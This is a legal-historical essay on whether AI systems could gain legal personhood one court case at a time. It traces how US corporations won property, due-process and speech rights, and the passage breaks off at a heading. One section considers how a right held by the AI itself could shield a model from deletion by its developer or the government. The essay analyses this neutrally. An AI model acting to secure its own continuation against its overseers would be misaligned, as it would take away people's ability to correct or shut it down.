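# How AI systems could acquire legal personhood through a series of court cases

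## What a legal person is and how courts extend rights one at a time

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Human beings are natural persons. Corporations, universities and states are artificial (or juridical) persons, which the law creates. Most other things are objects, which persons may own and whose effects they may have to answer for. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems currently count as objects. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) surveyed the law in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* and found that AI systems had this status everywhere the question had come up.

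American business corporations started with little more than the power to own property, make contracts and appear in court. Over two centuries they won most of the protections of the US Constitution through lawsuits that each settled one right, and no statute ever granted the whole set. Legal scholars now ask whether AI systems, or the companies that build and run them, could gain rights in a similar way. This question can be separated from whether a machine is conscious or deserves moral concern, since corporations acquired their rights without anyone having to show either.

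### Personhood as a bundle

Kurki (2023) argues in *Legal Personhood* that personhood is a bundle of separable elements, and that a legal person is an entity holding a good number of them. On the traditional definition, which Kurki calls the Orthodox View, a single right or duty is enough. But animal welfare laws arguably give animals rights, and hardly any lawyer would call a dog a legal person. Some elements of the bundle require no ability to act, so a newborn has them. These include protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, standing in court, and immunity from being owned. Others, such as criminal responsibility and the power to make contracts without a representative, require a holder who can act.

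The bundle of rights varies a good deal between kinds of legal person. Corporations can contract and sue, but Novelli, Floridi and Sartor point out in *AI as Legal Persons* that a corporation cannot be anyone's spouse or child.

| | Own property | Sue | Make contracts | Marry | Vote in federal elections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult US citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infant | Yes | Through a representative | Through a representative | No | No |
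| Business corporation | Yes | Yes, through its officers | Yes, through its officers | No | No |
| AI system today | No | No | Only on behalf of a person | No | No |

The choice of definition matters for a Virginia statute that gives a delivery robot on a sidewalk the rights and responsibilities of a pedestrian. On the Orthodox View, read literally, Virginia has created a new kind of legal person. Kurki doubts this, noting that the statute describes bicycles in much the same way and that a driver who crushed the robot would presumably compensate its owner. The legislature probably just wanted to avoid writing out the traffic rules twice.

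If personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, lawmakers can also design a new bundle. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) sketches a "Chartered Autonomous Entity" for goal-driven AI agents, with rights to perpetuity, property and contract, and duties that include transparency and keeping to a mandate. The listed rights do not include free speech or a hearing before the government acts.

A company can own a warehouse because a state's corporation law allows it. Whether it can also invoke the Constitution against the government is a separate question, which American courts have answered one right at a time. Kurki describes constitutional personhood for business corporations as a doctrine mostly limited to the United States.

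### How one right leads to the next

Courts rule on rights only when someone with standing brings a case. Standing requires an injury that the court can remedy, and that injury keeps the claim narrow. Suppose a city cancels a company's operating permit without a hearing, and the company sues. The court has to decide only whether the city owed this company a hearing over this permit. Its answer is the holding, which binds lower courts. The judge may add in passing that the Constitution protects companies just as it protects people. That remark is a dictum, which binds nobody because the outcome did not depend on it. Ten years later, though, a lawyer for another company with a different complaint may quote it, and a second court may build on it. The classic example is *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, an 1886 tax case that later courts cited for much more than it had decided.

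The distinction between holding and dictum should in theory prevent this, but it seldom does. In *Dicta, Schmicta*, Klein and Devins (2013) found that lower courts make real use of the distinction in about one case in 4,000 in the federal courts of appeals, one in 2,000 in the federal trial courts and one in 4,000 in state courts. They concluded that lower courts hardly ever refuse to follow a higher court's statement because it is dictum. The rates make the distinction look a little weaker than it is, since in many of the cases nobody will have relied on a doubtful dictum. Still, a judge who wants to rule narrowly cannot count on later judges to read the ruling narrowly.

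Pierre Leval, a federal appeals judge, argued in *Judging Under the Constitution* (2006) that a court fails in its constitutional duty to confront and decide a question when it accepts an earlier dictum as binding. Part of the cause may be electronic keyword searches. The legal scholar Judith Stinson, whose work *ASU News* summarised, blames them for letting lawyers lift a sentence from an opinion without understanding the case around it. The Supreme Court is also inconsistent. According to Kozel, in *Scope of Applicability*, federal courts occasionally insist on the distinction between holdings and dicta and at other times read precedent broadly.

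Some influential rulings come before trial. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction, an order that stops some conduct while the case is pending, based on who is likely to win. A higher court may overturn the order, but lawyers will cite its reasoning in the meantime.

Having a right also doesn't guarantee winning a case based on it. Once a court accepts that a law restricts, say, protected speech, it decides whether the government's reasons are good enough, and the answer often depends on which level of scrutiny it applies. Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test to pass, the law must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest and not burden much more speech than it needs to. A safety rule could therefore pass intermediate scrutiny but fail strict scrutiny.

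Courts can also decline to extend a right. Corporations, for instance, have been winning other protections for more than a century but still have no privilege against self-incrimination.

### Three theories of the corporation

To explain why a corporation should have a right, judges have drawn on three broad accounts of what a corporation is. Each would apply differently to an AI system.

The oldest theory of corporate personhood treats the corporation as a creation of the state. The Supreme Court gave the standard formulation in 1819, calling a corporation an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". A corporation therefore has only the rights the state gives it. Under this theory, a legislature could make an AI system a legal person with whatever rights it chose, and could presumably revoke that status later. A court asked to recognize an AI system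 as a person before such a statute existed would have nothing to enforce.

Others regard the corporation as an association of people. The shareholders had rights before they joined together, and the company asserts those rights for them. Such a right is derivative, meaning that an entity may assert it because it protects the people behind the entity or those who deal with it. This theory is hard to apply to AI because a language model has no members. Chesterman (2026) states the objection in *From Slaves to Synths?* that corporations are aggregations of humans, whereas AI systems are artifacts that humans have made. Lawrence Solum, who wrote an early and much-cited article on AI personhood in 1992, also rejected the corporate analogy, according to *Tool or Colleague?*, because he thought corporations depended on the rights and property of human beings. The theory does help the people around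 the AI, since a developer's shareholders and customers have rights.

An advocate for the AI itself would prefer the third theory, that a corporation is a real entity. An organised group can form plans and carry them out in ways that no single member does. On this view, the group exists before it is incorporated, and incorporation only gives it legal recognition. If status follows from what an entity can do, a system that pursues goals over months and keeps its agreements has at least the beginnings of a claim. But the group agents in the theory consist of human beings. A judge could accept that a board of directors is an entity distinct from its members without concluding anything about software. Chesterman adds that the theory has always appealed more to theorists and sociologists than to legislators and judges.

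Courts have never settled on one of the three theories, and Built In's *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?* notes that scholars haven't either. The theories partly answer different questions, so a judge can hold that a corporation is a distinct entity and also that the state created it. In a 1926 article that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* revisits, the American philosopher John Dewey proposed giving up the search for a theory. He suggested that "person" could mean only a unit that bears rights and duties. A court's decision on AI is hard to predict because no agreed theory requires a judge to accept or reject a claim to personhood.

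### Who would hold the right

Much of the confusion about "AI rights" comes from running together three possible holders.

The first is the developer or the operator. A developer is the company that trains an AI model and controls its weights, the stored numbers that make up the model and are used to run copies of it. An operator is the company or person that runs an AI system, and may also be the developer. Developers are usually corporations, so they already have property, speech and due-process rights, and a court can apply those rights to AI without ruling on the status of AI.

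When an AI runs a company, the legal person is the company, which is formed under ordinary business law even though the AI makes its decisions in practice. Brensing (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which AI systems act through operating companies bound to a stated purpose. Chesterman opposes personhood for AI at present, but allows that corporate structures could be created for AI systems if needed, provided that any limit on liability is transparent. In either case, the company owns the bank account and signs the lease, and the AI itself owns nothing.

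Finally, the AI itself might hold the right. Alexander and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. The AI could be a fictional person, like a corporation, which the law creates and can also end. Or it could be a non-fictional person, like a human being, which already exists and which the law recognises because of what it is. Non-fictional personhood would give the AI far more rights, since under international law and the laws of most states it brings a right to life and freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues also warn against taking the name of a case too literally. *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) let a court decide who owned the casks, without making the casks a party with rights.

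If a court blocked a government order to delete a model, the model's protection would depend on who held the right. If the developer held it, the model would survive only as long as the developer wanted to keep it. If a company run by an AI held it, the outcome would depend on who could dissolve the company or replace its management. Only a right held by the AI itself could protect the model from both the developer and the government.

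### What American courts have looked for

*Artificially Intelligent Persons* (Banteka, 2021, *Houston Law Review*) examines the reasons American courts have given for treating an artificial entity as a legal person. Banteka searched case law from 1809 onwards for phrases such as "legal person" and "juridical person", read the passages on personhood, and coded the conditions each court considered. The final sample had 53 cases: ten from the US Supreme Court, eight from federal appeals courts, fourteen from federal district courts, nine from state supreme courts and twelve from lower state courts.

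In 53 cases, the courts considered 32 different conditions for legal personhood. The most common, in 47 percent of the cases, was that a statute made the entity a person. The right to sue and be sued came up in 40 percent, and in 15 percent a court interpreted a statute to cover an entity it did not name. Scholars who write about AI personhood tend to discuss autonomy, intelligence and awareness, but the opinions almost never mentioned those qualities, and autonomy appeared in only one case. A quarter of the lower state court cases mentioned that the entity was made up of individuals, a condition that an AI system does not meet.

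Banteka concluded that courts have been inconsistent about legal personhood and that their rulings do not support extending it to AI. Banteka also concluded that the existing legal basis for personhood prevents courts from conferring it on AI systems and should make legislators hesitate to do so.

The evidence is better for the first conclusion than for the second. A tally of past reasons shows what courts have found relevant, but a court could still accept a new one. The sample's ten Supreme Court cases also omit two of the best-known steps in the growth of corporate constitutional rights, *Santa Clara* and *Citizens United* (the 2010 decision on corporate election spending). The study shows more about which entities count as persons under statutes and court rules than about how an entity that already counts as one gains constitutional rights.

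However, Banteka also noticed that courts often reason in a circle. They treat the ability to sue or make contracts as evidence that an entity is a legal person, although an entity has these abilities because it is one. An entity that obtained one such power by another route could then use it to argue for the next. Novelli and colleagues reach a similar view from the history of other groups and organisations. They expect courts to be unwilling to make AI systems legal persons without legislation, unless the systems have already exercised rights and filled social roles in practice for a long time.

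## How corporations won property and due-process rights

The US Constitution doesn't mention corporations. It protects "citizens", "persons" and "the people", and its drafters seem never to have discussed whether a company could count as any of them. Corporations' basic powers to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued came from English law, which William Blackstone had described in his eighteenth-century *Commentaries*, a standard reference for American lawyers. But a legislature could change those powers, so companies that wanted protection from legislatures had to look for it in the Constitution.

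In *We the Corporations*, Winkler (2018) traced how corporations won their rights. He found that companies usually won when the Supreme Court saw them as associations of people and let them assert their members' rights, and usually lost when it treated them as separate legal persons. Critics of corporate rights tend to assume that separate personhood helped companies win.

### A bank borrows its members' citizenship

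In 1805 Georgia taxed the Savannah branch of the Bank of the United States, a private company with a charter from Congress. The Bank refused to pay, and in April 1807 a tax collector named Peter Deveaux entered the branch and took two boxes of silver. The Bank expected to lose before Georgia's judges, so it sued in federal court to get its money back. Article III of the Constitution allows federal courts to hear suits "between Citizens of different States", and the question in *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux* was whether a corporation could sue under that clause.

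The two trial judges ruled that the Bank couldn't sue in federal court. They reasoned that Deveaux had taken the Bank's money, that the stockholders were not parties to the suit, and that the Bank was not a citizen. On appeal, the Bank's lawyer, Horace Binney, argued that the "real parties" were the Bank's members, who were citizens, and did not try to prove that the Bank was one. Deveaux's lawyer replied that the members had chosen to sue as a corporation, with an identity separate from their own, and could not now rely on their individual citizenship.

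Chief Justice John Marshall sided with the Bank in 1809. He conceded that a corporation was "certainly not a citizen" but thought the Court should "look beyond the corporate name" to the people using it. The clause existed to protect outsiders from biased local courts, and that bias could hurt a Pennsylvania stockholder as easily when he acted through a company as when he acted alone. The same reasoning also let outsiders sue companies in federal court. In a companion case, the future president John Quincy Adams won that right for two Boston men who wanted to sue a Rhode Island insurer.

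Marshall never explained who the members of a corporation were. Winkler points out that this mattered greatly, because the Court had held three years earlier that every plaintiff must come from a different state than every defendant. A bank with many stockholders probably had at least one in Georgia. Applied strictly, the ruling would have shut most large companies out of federal court as their shares spread across more states. The Court changed the rule in 1844 by treating a company as a citizen of the state that chartered it. In 1854 it adopted a presumption that all of a company's shareholders lived in that state, so courts effectively stopped examining where they actually lived.

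The Court also did not decide whether the tax was valid. Ten years later, in *McCulloch v. Maryland*, it held that states could not tax the Bank's successor.

### A charter becomes a contract

A 1769 royal charter put a board of trustees in charge of Dartmouth College. After the trustees removed John Wheelock as president, his allies in the New Hampshire legislature rewrote the charter to enlarge the board, create a separate board of overseers and let the governor appoint trustees. The old trustees sued under the clause of the U.S. Constitution that forbids states to pass any law "impairing the Obligation of Contracts".

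To rule for the trustees, the Court had to accept that a charter was a contract, that the college was a private institution rather than an arm of the state, and that the new laws changed the contract. Marshall accepted all three points in 1819. His reasoning about who had been wronged resembled that in *Deveaux*. Donors had given money on the terms of the charter, and the college, as the "assignee" of their rights, "stands in their place". The trustees' lawyer, Daniel Webster, had likewise argued for the rights of the individuals who made up the corporation.

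The opinion is best known for Marshall's description of a corporation as an "artificial being". In *Statement of Douglas T. Kendall*, his 2010 testimony to a Senate committee against the *Citizens United* ruling, Kendall reads that passage as a limit on what a corporation can claim. In *Corporate Person-hood and Constitutional Rights for Corporations*, a later survey of the cases, Winkler reads it as Marshall's reason for focusing on the donors rather than the college. The opinion supports both readings, because the charter defined what the college had and the donors' interest explained why the state could not take it away.

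The decision meant that a legislature could not unilaterally rewrite a business company's charter after granting it. But Justice Joseph Story had noted in a separate opinion that a legislature could reserve the power to amend a charter when granting it. States soon began to do this, and it became routine. In *Charles River Bridge* (1837), the Court also refused to read into a bridge company's charter a monopoly that the text did not grant. A company that relied on its contract with the state for protection therefore had only the protection the state had agreed to.

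### Two losses outside the home state

By the 1830s companies chartered in one state wanted to trade in others without special taxes and licences. Article IV entitles the citizens of each state to the "Privileges and Immunities of Citizens in the several States". If a bank could rely on its members' citizenship to get into federal court, it could presumably also rely on it to do business in Alabama.

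In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), banks trying to collect debts from Alabama residents argued that the Court should treat a corporation as individual citizens doing business together. Chief Justice Roger Taney rejected this argument. He wrote that a company's contract was the contract "of the legal entity", and that the company could claim only the rights its charter gave it. His best point was that stockholders did not have to pay the company's debts because the law treated the company as separate from them. If they wanted the rights of individual citizens, they should also accept liability for those debts, as partners in a firm do. The banks could still enforce their contracts because Alabama had not clearly forbidden out-of-state banks to make them, though it remained free to do so.

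*Paul v. Virginia* (1869) confirmed that corporations were not "citizens" protected by Article IV of the Constitution. Virginia required insurers from other states to deposit bonds with its treasurer before they could get a licence. Samuel Paul, who sold policies in Virginia for several New York companies, kept selling without one and was fined $50. He argued that the law discriminated against citizens of New York. Justice Stephen Field, writing for a unanimous Court, replied that "citizens" in Article IV meant natural persons who owed allegiance to a state. He reasoned that because a corporation existed only through the law of the state that created it, other states did not have to admit it. Field also held that an insurance policy was not interstate commerce, a position the Court abandoned in 1944. For decades states relied on *Paul* to exclude outside companies or set conditions on their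 entry.

Corporate lawyers found the different clause they needed in the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868 to protect people freed from slavery. The amendment protects the privileges of "citizens", but it also forbids states to deprive "any person" of life, liberty or property without due process of law, or to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws.

### The Southern Pacific cases

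California's 1879 constitution let most owners, but not railroads, subtract their mortgages from the taxable value of their property. The Southern Pacific Railroad refused to pay the resulting tax. When several counties sued for the money, the company argued that the state had denied it equal protection.

Field heard the cases first, because Supreme Court justices then also sat as trial judges. He had written *Paul*, but he read the word "person" differently from "citizen". He ruled for the railroad against San Mateo County in September 1882 and against Santa Clara County a year later. The 1883 decision, *County of Santa Clara v. Southern Pac. R. Co.*, lists six tax suits in its caption. Field compared the tax to a rule that allowed deductions to white owners but refused them to black owners. He also returned to Marshall's method of looking at the individuals in the company, reasoning that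 they did not lose their protection by associating.

Field was biased in the railroad's favor. According to Winkler's article *‘Corporations Are People’ Is Built on an Incredible 19th-Century Lie*, he was a confidant of its owner, Leland Stanford, and had advised the company on which lawyers to hire for these cases. While the San Mateo case was pending in the Supreme Court, Field also secretly gave the company's lawyers the justices' internal memos.

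Roscoe Conkling argued that case for the railroad in December 1882. He had led the Republican Party in Congress and had sat on the committee that drafted the Fourteenth Amendment. Earlier that year he had turned down a seat on the Court after the Senate confirmed him. Conkling argued that lawyers had long used "person" to include artificial persons, and that the people who adopted the amendment knew it. He also told the justices that an early draft had protected "citizens" and that the committee had changed the word to "person" to cover corporations. He produced the committee's unpublished journal as evidence.

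The journal was genuine, but Conkling misrepresented its meaning. Howard Jay Graham, a legal historian who later studied the argument, found that the committee had never changed "citizens" to "person" in the equal protection clause. No other committee member had ever suggested that the amendment covered corporations, and the subject did not come up in the public debates over ratification. Winkler reports that Graham called Conkling's performance "a deliberate, brazen forgery".

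The Court held the San Mateo case for three years without deciding it, and then the railroad settled. By then *Santa Clara* was ready to take its place. The company's lawyers, now without Conkling, left out the drafting story but still argued at length that corporations were persons under the amendment.

### What the Court decided in Santa Clara

In *Santa Clara*, decided on 10 May 1886, the Court ruled for the railroad because a state board had wrongly included fences in its tax assessment. California law had the board assess a railroad's "roadway", while local officials assessed improvements on the land, which included the fences between the tracks and the neighbouring farms. The trial court had found that the board valued the fences at $300 a mile, but not how much of the total valuation they accounted for. Since nobody could separate the lawful part of the tax from the unlawful part,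 the county could not collect any of it.

The railroad therefore won under state law, and the justices expressly declined to decide the "grave questions of constitutional law". Field complained in a companion case the same day. He wrote that corporations ran nearly all the great enterprises in the country, and he regretted that the Court had not felt a duty to decide whether the amendment protected them.

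The confusion came from the U.S. Supreme Court's reporter of decisions, J. C. Bancroft Davis, who edited the official volumes and wrote a summary, or headnote, for each case. The report of *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company* begins with Davis's statement that the "defendant Corporations are persons within the intent of the clause". Davis also recorded that, before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite told them the Court did not want to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations, because "We are all of opinion that it does."

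Readers could see the problem without opening the archives, because Davis noted in the same summary that the Court had "passed by" the constitutional questions in its opinion. Waite's remark was not a holding and was barely a dictum, since it appeared in no judge's opinion and the Court gave no reasons for it. In 1906, in *United States v. Detroit Timber and Lumber Company*, the Court warned lawyers that a headnote is the reporter's work and does not state the Court's decision.

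### How the remark became settled law

By 1906 the warning came too late for *Santa Clara*. The table follows the idea through some of the cases that repeated it.

| Case | What the justices wrote or announced about corporations | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| *Santa Clara* (1886) | Waite's remark before argument, with nothing in the opinion | Won, on California tax law |
| *Pembina Mining v. Pennsylvania* (1888) | Field: "person" includes private corporations | Lost; Pennsylvania could charge it a licence fee |
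| *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith* (1889) | Field: "It was so held in Santa Clara" | Lost; Iowa could make it pay double for livestock it killed |
| *Covington Turnpike v. Sandford* (1896) | The point is settled | Won a chance to contest a cut in its tolls |
| *Gulf, Colorado & Santa Fe Railway v. Ellis* (1897) | The point is "well settled" | Won; the Court struck down a Texas law |
| *Smyth v. Ames* (1898) | The point is settled | Won; the Court blocked Nebraska's railroad rates |

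In *Pembina* and *Beckwith* the companies lost anyway, so Field's statements were dicta. Field also knew that the sentence in *Beckwith* was false, because he had protested in 1886 that the Court had left the question open. When companies later won on this ground, the Court could cite several of its own opinions instead of arguing the point from the beginning.

*Ellis* arose from a claim against a railroad for a dead colt. A Texas statute required railroads, but not other defendants, to pay up to $10 toward the other side's lawyer if they failed to settle certain small claims and then lost in court. Ellis won $50 for the colt and $10 for the lawyer, and the railroad appealed over the $10. Justice David Brewer, writing for six of the nine justices, cited *Santa Clara* and called it "well settled" that corporations were persons under the amendment, so a state had no more power to deny equal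 protection to a corporation than to an individual. Brewer supported this by pointing to the people who ultimately owned the company's property, as Marshall might have done.

Kendall overstates how sudden and broad the change was by treating *Ellis* as the first ruling to give corporations the same constitutional rights as individuals. A railroad had already won under the Fourteenth Amendment in 1890, in a case about the price of carrying milk, and companies kept losing cases about other rights. But Kendall is right that the Court had come to rely on a claim it had never justified. Winkler counts only three or four justices since *Santa Clara* who have disagreed that corporations have Fourteenth Amendment rights, and notes that no opinion of the Court has ever explained why they do.

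### What historians dispute

In the 1920s and 1930s, many writers took Conkling's story as a confession. They believed the amendment's drafters had smuggled in what one writer called a "capitalist joker", a hidden provision for business to use later. Graham's work on the journal undermined this theory, which now has little support. The drafters don't seem to have planned anything for corporations. Historians still disagree about the people who came after them.

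In *Why Corporations Always Win at the Supreme Court*, an interview on the podcast Capitalisn't, Winkler is certain that Conkling lied but only suspects that the justices found out, since no record shows it. He suspects this because they left Conkling's case undecided for three years and the railroad's other lawyers dropped the drafting history argument in the next case. The suspicion is reasonable, but the lawyers could have dropped the argument because it was weak, even if no justice had exposed it.

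Davis, the reporter, had once been president of a small railroad, which has encouraged suggestions that he planted the headnote. Winkler calls the summary wildly inaccurate but leaves open whether it was a mistake or something worse. Davis did misdescribe the holding, but his letters with Waite, which the biographer C. Peter Magrath published in 1963, make deliberate fraud less likely. Davis asked the Chief Justice whether he had the remark right, and Waite answered that the wording was accurate enough. Because the Court had avoided the constitutional question, Waite left it to Davis whether to print the remark.

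The legal historians Morton Horwitz and Gregory Mark, whose work Winkler draws on, argue that lawyers and judges of the 1880s thought of a company more as a partnership than as a real person, and protected it for the sake of its shareholders. They reject the more popular belief that the Court in *Santa Clara* declared the corporation to be a real person. Field's trial opinions fit their account. Waite's one sentence is compatible with any theory of the corporation and doesn't depend on one.

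It is tempting to conclude that corporate rights rest on a clerical error. I doubt the result would have been different without the headnote.

 

Field had already ruled for the railroad twice, and Waite said before oral argument that all nine justices agreed on the point. The headnote mainly let the Court avoid giving reasons, and those reasons might have limited the ruling. An opinion based on shareholders' property, for example, would have given later companies less support when they claimed rights unrelated to property.

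### Due process and railroad rates

A company could invoke equal protection only against a law that treated it worse than others, but it could invoke due process even against a law that applied to everyone in the same business. Railroads used due process to challenge the prices that states set for them.

Corporations started from a weak position. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of Chicago grain warehouses, reasoning that such businesses affected the public interest. Chief Justice Waite wrote that people who thought a legislature had abused this power should go to the polls, not the courts. In 1886 he qualified this, writing that the power to regulate was not a power to destroy and that a state could not make a railroad carry goods for nothing.

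In *Chicago, Milwaukee and St. Paul Railway v. Minnesota* (1890), the Supreme Court began to use the right to due process to protect the value of a company's business. A state commission had ordered the railroad to cut its charge for carrying milk from 3 cents a gallon to 2½, and Minnesota's courts had read the statute as making the commission's rate final. The Supreme Court held that the railroad had a right to have judges decide whether the rate was reasonable. It reasoned that a company that could not charge a reasonable rate lost the use of its property, and that if no court could review the rate, the company lost that property without due process.

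*Smyth v. Ames* (1898) went further by setting a standard for judges to apply. Nebraska had cut freight rates by almost 30 percent on average, and shareholders of several railroads sued. The Court held that a company was entitled to a fair return on the fair value of the property it used for the public. Regulators and courts spent decades trying to apply this formula, partly because it was circular, since a railroad's value depends on what it can charge. The Court abandoned it in 1944 and gave regulators much more freedom. Companies still kept the underlying right to due process, and modern courts use different tests to decide what process the government owes them.

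### Searches, testimony and the limits of borrowing

*Hale v. Henkel* (1906) came out of Theodore Roosevelt's campaign against the trusts. A federal grand jury investigating the tobacco trade ordered Edwin Hale, an officer of one of the companies, to testify and bring a large part of the company's papers. Hale refused. The company's side invoked the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Fifth, which protects a person from having to be a witness against himself.

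Justice Henry Billings Brown decided the two claims differently and used a different idea of the corporation for each. On searches, he described a corporation as "but an association of individuals under an assumed name", whose members gave up no appropriate protection by forming it. He therefore found the demand for papers too broad. On self-incrimination, he treated the corporation as separate from Hale, who could refuse to incriminate himself but could not refuse on the company's behalf. Brown also called the corporation "a creature of the State", which had given it special privileges and could investigate whether it had abused them. Hale, who had refused to answer any questions, stayed in contempt.

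Winkler remarks that the Court's logic seems to flip between one right and the other. The reason may be practical. A ban on sweeping searches still lets the government ask for specific records, but a corporate privilege against self-incrimination could have made most business records unavailable and antitrust law very hard to enforce. If this concern moved the Court, it used theories of the corporation to justify a decision it had already reached, and the government's need to inspect companies mattered more than either theory.

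The Court made similar distinctions in the next two years. In 1907 it upheld a California law that made a racetrack company admit anyone with a ticket, holding that the liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment belonged to natural persons. In *Berea College v. Kentucky* (1908), it upheld, as applied to corporations, a Kentucky statute that prohibited teaching black and white students together. The Court reasoned that a state could withhold from a corporation powers that it could not deny to an individual. Winkler writes in *The Untold Story of the Corporate Rights Movement* that corporations in this period had rights of property but not of personal liberty.

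### Who used the Fourteenth Amendment, and how

Between 1868 and 1912 the Supreme Court decided 312 Fourteenth Amendment cases on the rights of corporations and 28 on the rights of African Americans. Winkler takes these figures from a scholar who set out in 1912 to find every case the Court had heard under the amendment. This was presumably Collins (1912), in *The Fourteenth amendment and the states*. Collins thought corporations had "practically appropriated" a measure meant to protect human rights against property rights.

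Winkler describes the numbers as counts of cases dealing with each group's rights, though people often repeat them as counts of lawsuits that each group brought. In *Santa Clara*, for example, the county sued and the railroad defended. The numbers also don't separate wins from losses. Companies lost both *Pembina* and *Beckwith*, which concerned corporate rights. The ratio instead reflects how many chances the Court had to develop the law for companies, and how few it had, or took, to develop it for the people the amendment was written for.

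Companies deliberately created many of their chances to win rights in court. The Bank of the United States openly hoped that its refusal to pay Georgia's tax would bring the dispute to the Supreme Court. The Southern Pacific did the same on a larger scale, with more than 60 suits that its lawyers called test cases. A litigant with that many cases can settle one that is going badly and wait for another, an option that a county with a single tax case lacks. Winkler's *The Long History of Corporate Rights* describes risky lawsuits as an ordinary business expense that sometimes pays off very well. Even a failed suit may discourage a legislature from passing the next law, because defending a statute costs money.

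Money drove the litigation, but companies also needed a legal argument. They argued that a company could claim the rights of its members, which let judges protect it without deciding what a company is. An AI system suing for itself would have no members whose rights it could claim. It would need something closer to Waite's remark, a statement that it is a person, made with little explanation, which later judges repeat until they no longer ask where it came from.

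Even then, an AI system would hold only the right in question. The Bank's success in 1809 did not help the banks in Alabama thirty years later, and the tobacco companies won one right and were denied another on the same day. In 1910 a railroad could go to federal court, challenge a discriminatory tax, demand a fair return and resist a sweeping search, but the Supreme Court had not yet held that the railroad had any right to free speech.

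## How corporations won speech rights

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge "the freedom of speech, or of the press" but does not specify who holds that freedom. For most of its history it restrained only the federal government, so a speaker who wanted to challenge a state law had to rely on the Fourteenth Amendment. By 1900 corporations had won protection for their property under that amendment. A dispute over life insurance raised the question of whether it also protected their liberty.

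### Liberty for natural persons only

In *Northwestern National Life Insurance Company v. Riggs* (1906), the Supreme Court said that the Fourteenth Amendment protects "the liberty of natural, not artificial persons". A Minnesota company had refused to pay out on Eber Roloson's life insurance after he died in 1903, alleging that he had lied about his health. A Missouri statute allowed that defence only if what he had lied about contributed to his death, and the company argued that the statute took away its liberty without due process. Justice John Marshall Harlan answered the liberty argument in one sentence, without giving a reason or citing a case.

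Twelve weeks later, Harlan repeated the sentence in *Western Turf Association v. Greenberg* (1907), the racetrack case, citing only *Riggs*. The track's lawyer said the track had ejected Greenberg, a ticket holder, because he insisted on publishing a racing chart there after it had sold that privilege to others. If anyone in the case had a speech claim, it was probably Greenberg, but the Court did not discuss one.

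The rule spread much as the *Santa Clara* remark had, with courts repeating a sentence that nobody had defended, but this one hurt companies. They could often get around it by arguing that a law violated their property rights instead. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the Court repeated that corporations could not claim Fourteenth Amendment liberty, but it still ruled for two incorporated private schools because Oregon's law requiring children to attend public school would have destroyed their business.

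### Newspapers and membership lists

In 1934 Louisiana put a 2 percent tax on the advertising receipts of publications that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Grosjean v. American Press Co* credits Senator Huey Long with influence over the law. The tax applied to thirteen newspapers owned by nine companies, but not to 120 weeklies or to four rival dailies with sales just below the cutoff. When the companies sued, the state's lawyers relied on the *Riggs* rule and printed the word "NATURAL" in capitals.

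The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's tax in 1936. Justice George Sutherland agreed that a corporation was not a "citizen" but held that it was a "person" under the due process clause. He cited *Covington Turnpike* and *Smyth v. Ames*, which concerned tolls and railroad rates, but did not explain why a corporation with property rights should also have a right to liberty. Most of his opinion concerns the public's access to information. He compared the tax to the duties that Britain had imposed on newspapers from 1712, which opponents called "taxes on knowledge". He wrote that Louisiana's tax was bad not because it took the publishers' money but because it was a device "to limit the circulation of information to which the public is entitled".

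For a while only the press benefited. In *Hague v. CIO* (1939), the Court protected union organisers whom Jersey City had stopped from holding meetings, but the leading opinions excluded their co-plaintiff, the American Civil Liberties Union, which existed to defend free speech, because it was a corporation. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone cited *Riggs* in support.

Alabama tried to use the same weakness against the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a nonprofit corporation chartered in New York. In 1956 the state sued to expel it for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation and obtained a court order for its records. The NAACP eventually handed over nearly everything, including its officers' names, but withheld the names of its ordinary members. A state judge held it in contempt and fined it $100,000.

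A party can normally assert only its own constitutional rights. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court made an exception and let the NAACP assert its members' right to anonymity, because members who came forward to defend that anonymity would have lost it. The Court also called the association and its members "in every practical sense identical". The NAACP had shown that members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. Alabama said it wanted the membership list to find out whether the NAACP did business in the state, which was a weak reason because the NAACP had already admitted that it did. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the grandson and namesake of the justice who wrote *Riggs*, wrote the unanimous opinion.

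The exception depended on a close match between the group and the people in it. It suits an association that people join to promote their opinions much better than a bank, whose shares people buy for the dividends. When banks did claim a right to political speech, they won on a different argument.

### From the speaker to the audience

That argument came from *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), a challenge to a Virginia law that made it unprofessional conduct for pharmacists to advertise prescription drug prices. The Court had held in 1942 that the First Amendment did not protect purely commercial advertising, so pharmacists had a poor claim. The plaintiffs were customers instead, namely two organisations with many members who used prescription drugs and one woman who had to take them daily.

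The Court ruled for them by seven votes to one. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that when a speaker is willing, the First Amendment protects the communication, and therefore its recipients as well as its source. He thought many consumers cared more about prices than about the day's political debate, and he had evidence that they needed the information. In one part of Virginia, the same quantity of an antibiotic cost $1.20 at one pharmacy and $9 at another. The state feared that customers would choose cheap pharmacists over careful ones, but Blackmun replied that the state could not protect people by keeping them ignorant of lawful prices.

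This is the listener's right in its original form. It let listeners overturn a limit on someone else's speech, and it made the speaker's status much less important. It still assumed a willing speaker, which nobody doubted in Virginia because the pharmacists were human beings or companies with drugs to sell.

### The Massachusetts income tax

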